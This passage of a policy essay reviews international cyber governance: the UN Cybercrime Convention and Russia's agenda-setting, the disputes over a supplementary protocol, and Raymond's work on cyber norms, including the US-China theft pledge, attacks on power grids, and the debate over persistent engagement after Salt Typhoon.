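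Pavlova and her co-authors conclude that Russia can set an agenda without controlling the result. Painter, a former US diplomat, has some stake in this argument, but the comparison of the drafts with the treaty supports it. It contradicts the 2019 article's prediction that the treaty would help governments repress dissent, at least on the list of crimes, but is less of a problem for the theory behind the article. The General Assembly had decided in 2021 that, without consensus, the committee would need a two-thirds majority on matters of substance. Russia's 79 votes in 2019 were only 57 percent of the yes and no votes cast. The rule therefore limited what Russia could do with its earlier procedural victory, and Raymond would expect procedural rules of this kind to matter.

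The treaty still worries human rights groups. It requires states to be able to intercept internet traffic and preserve electronic evidence for other countries' investigators. It also lets them exchange evidence on any "serious crime", defined as any offense with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A government that punishes online criticism with five years in prison can therefore ask for help under the treaty. The other country may refuse if it suspects political persecution, but another autocracy probably wouldn't. The Atlantic Council's *The UN finally advances a convention on cybercrime* warned of risks to human rights, cybersecurity and national security even after the worst proposals were dropped.

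Raymond and Sherman remained pessimistic. In October 2024, two months after the committee had agreed on the text, they published "Russia's UN Cyber Treaty is a Warning for the Future of the Internet" on the website Binding Hook. *The Hanoi Convention* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, goes further and calls the treaty "Russian-drafted" and a major win for Moscow. "Russian-drafted" is misleading, since little of Russia's draft survived. Calling the treaty a major win is partly right, because Russia wanted a binding UN treaty in this field and got one after years of Western opposition.

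Russia's government does not seem entirely happy with the UN Cybercrime Convention. It planned to send the treaty to parliament by the end of 2026 with reservations, but their content was still unknown in August. One may concern the clause on settling disputes in court, which states can opt out of when they ratify. Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* suggests that this clause could bring Russia before the International Court of Justice over cyber operations.

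### Why governments signed

Seventy-two states signed the UN Cybercrime Convention in Hanoi on October 25 and 26, 2025. The United States did not sign and sent no senior officials, according to Global Network Initiative's *Shaping the UN Cybercrime Convention*. By May 2026 only two more countries had signed, and Pavlova and her co-authors wrote that momentum was slowing. But by December 4, 2026, the treaty had 96 signatures, including those of Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and two-thirds of the EU's members, according to Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. The treaty closes for signature at the end of December, which may explain part of the rush. Signing does not bind a state to its terms. The treaty needs 40 ratifications to take effect, and only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified it.

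Many signatories have no interest in Russia's ideas about information. Indonesia signed the UN cybercrime treaty in September 2026. Lai (2026), in *Indonesia signs UN treaty to combat, prevent cybercrime*, presents it as a tool against cross-border scams, online gambling and child pornography. Agusman and Rosandry (2026), in *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty*, urge the government to ratify it before international crime syndicates outpace the law. These are ordinary policing concerns. If a gang in one country robs people in a second and keeps its records on a server in a third, investigators need a legal way to get those records. Most African and Asian governments never joined the Budapest Convention, and many wanted a treaty they had helped write.

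These motives weaken the claim that Russia leads an authoritarian majority, but they help explain how it wins votes. Russia offered a global treaty against crime to governments that needed one, while Western countries mostly offered some practical assistance and a treaty that Europeans had drafted. Pavlova and her co-authors concede that many states saw no legitimate Western alternative. A sponsor with illiberal aims can succeed without persuading anyone to share those aims, as long as other governments want the same treaty for other reasons.

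Support for the treaty may disappear if it doesn't help the police. The United States and a few of its partners have jurisdiction over most of the electronic evidence that investigators need. The US government has cut funding for programs that train foreign cyber investigators, and it attended the latest round of talks only as an observer. If the United States doesn't join, the treaty will do little for an Indonesian detective who wants an American company's records.

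### How united the autocracies are

Raymond and Sherman group Russia and China together, but several scholars think such groupings exaggerate how well autocracies cooperate. Harnisch's *Spreading Cyber-Autocracy?* (2020) examines the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a regional security body that includes Russia, China and several Central Asian states. Harnisch found that research on the subject overstates the members' unity and their success in exporting repressive rules, and neglects their lasting conflicts. The Lowy Institute's *The rise of authoritarian cooperation* describes cooperation among autocracies in general as transactional and leaderless, with no shared plan for a different world order.

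At the UN, nine states sponsored the 2019 cybercrime resolution, but only Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria joined Russia in submitting its draft information security treaty in 2023. Among other things, Russia's proposal would bar states from using propaganda to interfere in other states' affairs. China called the treaty concept a good foundation while resisting proposals to make states more accountable for malicious cyber activity. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, many states, including Sweden, South Korea, Colombia, Austria and the United States, see no gap in existing law that such a treaty would fill.

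Authoritarian multilateralism does not require much unity, however. A few persistent governments can keep putting a proposal forward until enough others find a reason to vote for it, as happened with cybercrime. Harnisch also suggests that great powers may promote their norms globally when their involvement in regional bodies limits agreement there. The evidence of disunity weakens the fear that Russia and China will soon lead a bloc able to rewrite the internet's rules much more than it weakens the claim that their diplomats have become good at using the UN.

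### The fight over a protocol

Russia and China are now trying to add to the UN Cybercrime Convention what they failed to get in 2024. The UN has scheduled a meeting in January 2027 to consider a supplementary protocol, which could widen the treaty. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla 2026) describes their proposals. Russia wants to add extremism, public disorder, offenses involving historical content, and a catch-all for other unlawful acts that cause substantial harm. It also wants broader powers for electronic surveillance and online undercover work. China's proposed additions include online gambling, intellectual property offenses and the deliberate spread of false information with AI. China would also make payment and advertising companies potentially liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services.

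The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have asked for evidence that existing law is inadequate before anyone writes new offenses. Undecided states are again between the two sides, because some proposals address harms that worry them. Brazil, for example, has raised online violence against women and children, and Indonesia is concerned about gambling, which is also on China's list. Russia and China could gain support for a broad protocol by including such offenses.

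In January 2026, governments failed to agree on rules of procedure for the conference that will oversee the treaty, mainly because they disagreed over how far civil society groups and companies may take part. Pavlova and her co-authors blame Russia's inflexibility and think it may backfire, since democracies will find it easier to stay out of a closed process.

The conference cannot adopt a protocol until at least 60 states have ratified the treaty, and only states that have ratified it can vote. Democracies that refuse to ratify would make the treaty less useful to police, but they would leave the vote on any protocol to others. Sherman and Raymond described much the same choice in 2019.

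## What makes a cyber norm take hold or fail

Conquest was once an ordinary way for states to gain territory, and plunder was a normal part of war. Most governments now treat both as wrong, though some still break the rule on conquest, as Russia did when it seized Crimea. In *Managing Decentralized Cyber Governance*, Raymond (2016) examines such bans to judge whether states could outlaw harmful conduct in cyberspace. The chemical weapons treaty provides for extensive inspections, the biological weapons treaty provides for none, and efforts to control the small arms trade have been less successful than either. Raymond thinks cyber bans are worth pursuing but will not be enough, and he supports this view mostly by comparing hacking with conduct that states have managed to ban.

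### What helps or hinders a ban

States usually ban conduct that most people find immoral, such as torture or genocide, but hacking seldom causes that kind of revulsion. Some governments and their citizens may even think that a state ought to help its national companies, and so see stealing a foreign rival's designs as more of a public service than a crime.

Drawing on the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, Raymond argues that campaigns for a ban also do best when the conduct physically harms innocent people and anyone can see how. A landmine that maims a child fits this pattern. When hackers copy a manufacturer's files, however, the victim is a company, the loss may show up in its sales years later, and few voters or ministers could trace how the theft caused it.

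A norm's success also depends on how powerful its supporters and opponents are. The United States championed a norm against commercial cyber theft, but revelations about its own spying undermined the effort. Companies that lost secrets could have joined the campaign, but many prefer not to disclose break-ins, to protect their reputation and share price. Most technology firms and civil society groups focused instead on privacy and other human rights issues.

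Even a government that dislikes hacking may want to keep the tools, because its soldiers and spies use the same kinds of malicious code as the criminals it wants to stop. The tools are also easy to get from suppliers in many countries, so their spread is hard to control. It is often difficult to prove who used them, and a government that expects to escape blame has less reason to obey a norm.

Raymond doesn't rank these conditions or say how many a ban needs, so they are more useful for comparing two norms than for predicting whether either will last.

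### Soft law and dead letters

Raymond prefers soft law partly because so many private actors are involved. A treaty binds only states, but companies own most of the internet's infrastructure and criminals carry out many of the attacks. A treaty would also make governments responsible for policing a network of several billion devices and for helping with a very large number of requests from foreign investigators. Raymond doubts that even rich democracies could manage this. Soft law is also easier to negotiate, and companies can take part in it directly.

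Raymond thinks a formal rule that nobody obeys can do harm. If states sign a ban and then ignore it, violators can argue that nobody really considers the conduct wrong. He also holds that broken norms can still matter. These two views are consistent only if a norm's survival depends on whether others keep objecting when it is broken.

But in that case, states can end up ignoring a voluntary norm as easily as a treaty. Soft law may limit the damage because governments have committed less to it, but it doesn't make them more likely to object to violations.

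### The US-China pledge on commercial theft

In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support "cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies a competitive advantage. They also agreed on new official contacts for reviewing allegations of cybercrime. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage, so a Chinese agency could still steal American military plans without breaking it.

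Raymond's conditions suggest a weak norm. The victims were companies, the harm was hard to trace, and China's leaders had no obvious moral objection to the conduct. But the norm had a determined champion in the United States. The Strategist's *Hacking for ca$h* (2018) describes how Washington slowly increased the pressure on Beijing. In 2013, for example, a high-level American commission put the total cost of intellectual property theft at $300 billion a year and blamed China for 50 to 80 percent of it.

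The early evidence was mixed. Within three weeks of the pledge, the security firm CrowdStrike reported new attempts to break into its customers' networks (Addady 2015, *Cybersecurity firm says China is still hacking American companies, despite agreement*). But according to the Council on Foreign Relations, another firm, FireEye, found that break-ins by the China-based groups it tracked had fallen from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. China later made similar promises to Australia, Canada and Britain, and accepted a G20 statement against commercial cyber theft.

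FireEye's numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The count starts two and a half years before the pledge, so some of the fall may have happened before it, for other reasons. The firm could also count only the break-ins it detected, and it would detect fewer if hackers became more careful.

By 2018 experts disagreed about whether the pledge still held. In July James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said that most people thought it did, but warned that the trade war could end it (Mitchell, *CSIS' Lewis*, 2018). The same month William Evanina, the top US counterintelligence official, told reporters that the agreement had produced only a "lull" (Defense One, *China Is Still Stealing America's Business Secrets, US Officials Say*, 2018). That September the Australian Strategic Policy Institute published a study based on public reporting and interviews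 with officials and security companies. Segal, a China and technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes its finding that China was "clearly, or likely to be, in breach" of its promises to the United States, Australia and Germany.

Part of the disagreement comes from the pledge's wording. Whether a theft breaks the pledge depends on what the theft was for, which an outsider can rarely see. Hackers who take the design of a jet engine may want it for the air force or for a company that builds airliners, and the same state-owned firm may supply both. *Careful what you wish for* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes such ambiguities as a gray zone around non-compliance.

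Chinese hacking in general has continued. Of the 268 state-linked incidents recorded outside the Russia-Ukraine war between January 2020 and June 2025, the European think tank interface attributes 78 to China. Those figures cover every kind of operation, so they don't show how much commercial theft there has been.

American pressure probably led to a real but temporary reduction in hacking, and to more careful hacking. The Cipher Brief argues that China's apparent compliance did not come from a new belief that private firms are illegitimate targets. The American distinction between state and company means little in an economy where the state owns the most important industries. China also had not admitted to any past theft, so it gave up little by making the promise. This supports Raymond's point about moral revulsion, because a state that sees nothing wrong with the conduct has little reason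 to hold back once the pressure eases.

Raymond expected imperfect compliance in 2016 but thought the pledge might be valuable anyway, because others could criticize China by a standard it had accepted. He compared it to the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which the Soviet Union accepted human rights language that later helped undermine communist rule. Foreign officials and researchers have used the pledge to criticize China. But the Helsinki language was powerful largely because dissidents inside the Soviet bloc took it up, and no comparable group in China is demanding that the government stop stealing trade secrets for Chinese companies.

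### Attacks on power grids

The norm against attacking critical infrastructure seems to meet Raymond's conditions much better. Power cuts can kill hospital patients, and anyone can understand how. The United States also backed the norm and, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*, got it adopted.

Raymond dates the norm against attacking critical infrastructure to 2013 in his chapter of Chesney, Shires and Smeets's *Cyberspace and Instability* (2023), but this appears to be a mistake. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2013) discusses threats to critical infrastructure and recommends cooperation against them, but its section on norms does not include this one. The norm first appears in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015).

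Raymond and many others describe the norm against damaging critical infrastructure as a rule for peacetime, but the 2015 text doesn't use that word. Under the text, a state should not damage or impair critical infrastructure through cyber activity "contrary to its obligations under international law". The norm can therefore apply during a war too, since the law of armed conflict also protects civilian objects. It is also narrower than the usual summary suggests, because it forbids only what international law already forbids, so a state that reads the law loosely can read the norm loosely as well.

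The experts finished their report in June 2015. That December hackers cut power to part of Ukraine, and a second attack hit Kyiv a year later. Russia is the main suspect and has denied responsibility. According to Raymond, the US position is that the attacks didn't violate the norm because Russia and Ukraine were already in conflict.

This response probably damaged the norm more than the attacks did, because the norm's main sponsor was saying there had been no breach to condemn. In October 2020 the US Justice Department did charge six Russian military intelligence officers over the grid attacks, among other operations. But it charged them under American computer-crime and fraud laws, which didn't settle whether the attacks broke the UN norm.

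Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested the norm further. Depp, in *In Cyberspace, Actions—Not Words—Define Norms*, notes that Russia used cyberattacks much less than many had predicted for the opening of a war. Depp suggests that Ukraine's defenses held, that cyberwar is harder than people thought, or that Russia was saving some capabilities for later. The norm is an even less likely explanation, because a government that thought civilian power supplies were off limits would not bomb power stations with missiles and drones, as Russia has done in Ukraine.

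The wording also causes problems in peacetime. The 2015 report lets each state decide which infrastructure is critical and only invites states to publish their lists. Its norm on critical infrastructure covers damage and disruption, so secretly copying data from a phone network may not violate it. According to interface, the UN norms often lack clarity, practical guidance and enforcement, and it is unclear how far states with advanced hacking programs try to comply with international law at all.

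The norm that should have done better has not clearly done so. Revulsion and visible harm may help governments agree on a text, but they seem to do little to restrain a government that is already at war and can deny what it did.

### The responsibility to troubleshoot

Bans also can't prevent accidents. Pakistan once tried to block YouTube for its own population and knocked the site offline around the world. A rule against malicious attacks wouldn't have applied, because nobody meant to cause the outage. Because the internet's networks share equipment and protocols, a mistake in one country can break things in another, and Raymond argues that this would be a problem even in "a world of angels".

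He therefore proposes a "responsibility to troubleshoot", a norm that everyone with the means should help in good faith to repair internet disruptions, whoever caused them. The duty would fall on states, international organizations, technology firms, large commercial users and some civil society groups. The lawyer Duncan Hollis had suggested something similar in 2011, modeled on the distress call that obliges ships to help each other at sea.

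Raymond gives two reasons why anyone would owe this duty. He describes the internet as a set of nested clubs: the customers of one provider, the users in one country, and all users everywhere. The first reason is that each smaller club has an interest in helping the others so that they will help in return. The second is that everyone also belongs to the global club and could owe its other members something for that reason alone. Raymond expects the appeal to mutual benefit to persuade more people, since most feel little loyalty to internet users as a whole.

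The name recalls the responsibility to protect, the principle that each state must protect its population from atrocities such as genocide, and that other states may step in if it fails. The two duties differ in several ways:

| | Responsibility to protect | Responsibility to troubleshoot |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | States, and the international community if a state fails | States, firms and other organizations |
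| To whom | A state's own population first | Internet users everywhere |
| What triggers it | Genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity | Disruptions of the internet, including accidents |
| Means | Peaceful if possible, force as a last resort | Peaceful cooperation only |

Raymond would start by presuming that a disruption was an accident. This presumption makes it easier for a government to cooperate without admitting guilt, and lowers the risk of retaliation against the wrong party. If the government then refuses to help, others have some reason to suspect that it wanted the disruption.

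Computer emergency response teams, which handle break-ins and outages for a country, company or university, would do much of the practical work. Since 1990 many have coordinated through the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, which has few members in Africa and the Middle East. Raymond wants more teams in those regions, better training, and a global clearinghouse to circulate warnings and connect victims with trusted helpers. He also wants stable funding and safeguards for the private data that responders see. Poor funding contributed to Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that went unnoticed until 2014.

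The 2015 United Nations report contains parts of this idea. Besides the norm against attacking emergency response teams, it includes the norms that states should not use their own teams to attack others and should answer "appropriate requests" for help when malicious acts threaten another state's critical infrastructure. Raymond objects that these norms leave out accidents and most ordinary companies, and that nobody has defined an appropriate request. The UN's newer directory of contact points is a small step toward his clearinghouse, but it connects only governments.

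The proposal suits accidents and crime much better than espionage. A government that has broken into a foreign network has an incentive to offer polite but useless help, which would satisfy the presumption of good faith. Emergency teams may also hesitate to share details of a weakness with a country whose spies could use it. Even so, states would give up little by accepting the duty, and those that want a working internet already do some of what it requires.

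### Persistent engagement and Salt Typhoon

In 2018, the US military adopted persistent engagement, a strategy of operating continuously in adversaries' networks. Supporters expect it to disrupt hostile operations and, over time, to teach other governments which conduct the United States will not tolerate.

Emily Goldman, a strategist at US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, defends the policy in Cyber Command's 2018 vision in her chapter of *Cyberspace and Instability*. She led the team that wrote the vision. She argues that China and Russia gain through long campaigns of small operations, none of them serious enough to justify a military response. Sanctions and indictments come after the damage and have not stopped the campaigns.

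Goldman argues that better norms have to come from practice. The United States can no longer impose them, as it could when it produced 60 percent of the world's output after the Second World War. It could set a good example, but rivals may mistake restraint for acceptance, and they still benefit from bad behavior. Waiting for a catastrophe to change minds would be irresponsible. Goldman compares norms to the common law, which judges built up case by case, and argues that theft and interference became normal because democracies failed to resist them early. She wants the UN talks to continue, backed by operations. Depp likewise cites the war in Ukraine as an example of norms developing through what states do.

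Raymond and Typhaine Joffe reached the opposite conclusion in March 2025, in The Strategist's *Defence, not more assertive cyber activity, is the right response*. They were writing about Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China. The group broke into Verizon, AT&T, T-Mobile and other American telecoms companies, went undetected for more than a year, and obtained records of citizens' calls and communications important to national security agencies. Some of the equipment was obsolete or unpatched, and some systems lacked multi-factor authentication, a basic protection that requires more than a password.

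Raymond and Joffe agree that governments learn from each other's operations, but think they learn the wrong lesson. If the United States keeps breaking into foreign networks, including systems like those Salt Typhoon entered, China and others may conclude that large intrusions are a normal part of competition. Raymond and Joffe expect this to make intrusions more common and norms of restraint harder to establish, though not to start a war. They would prefer spending on defense, stricter security rules for telecoms companies, and less legal protection for firms that sell insecure software.

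The record so far doesn't settle the argument. Chinese hackers were stealing on a large scale well before the United States adopted its strategy of persistence in 2018, so the strategy can't have caused the theft to begin. It hasn't stopped the hacking either, since after six years they carried out one of the most serious known intrusions into American networks. Raymond and Joffe concede that American restraint would probably not change China's behavior soon, which makes their approach hard to test too.

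Secrecy weakens Goldman's comparison with the common law, which supports Raymond and Joffe. Judges publish their reasons, so people can learn what the rule is, but most cyber operations are secret. A Chinese officer whose server stops working may not know who did it, let alone which rule the Americans were defending. Goldman would answer that diplomats should explain the limits openly, but her chapter shows that America's allies disagree about them. Britain holds that some remote operations in another country's networks need no consent, while the Netherlands considers them a violation of sovereignty.

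The argument for better defense is easier to accept, since patching old equipment would help whichever side is right about norms. It also doesn't require giving up persistent engagement, because a government can repair its own networks while disrupting foreign hackers. Raymond and Joffe are more convincing when they question how much large-scale spying the United States should do while asking others to refrain. Other states may draw very different lessons from an operation that shuts down a criminal server than from one that copies a foreign phone company's records, but Raymond and Joffe treat both as part of the same trend.

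They develop the argument in a forthcoming chapter on the unintended consequences of persistent engagement for the internet's "public core", the shared protocols, cables and address systems that keep it running. It will appear in Broeders and Sukumar's *Protecting the Internet's Core*, which a bookseller lists for January 2027.

### More devices, more rules

In his chapter in *Cyberspace and Instability*, Raymond suggests that such disputes will multiply as companies and governments connect cars, factory machines and city infrastructure to the internet. Network equipment maker Cisco predicted 29.3 billion connected devices by 2023. Each can fall under several sets of rules at once. A sensor that measures air pollution, for example, may also record people's movements or military activity, which brings in privacy law and national security as well as environmental rules. Officials then have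 to decide which rules apply, who may enforce them and what to do when they conflict, often across borders. Even two partners with broadly similar values, the European Union and the United States, have struggled for years to agree on transfers of personal data. Raymond therefore wants governments to treat the rules and bodies that govern the internet as critical infrastructure themselves, and to build better ways of settling disputes about them. He doesn't show that connected devices have already made governance fail, and governments have long coped with overlapping rules in trade and shipping. But the devices give attackers more targets and make it harder to say which systems a norm on critical infrastructure protects.
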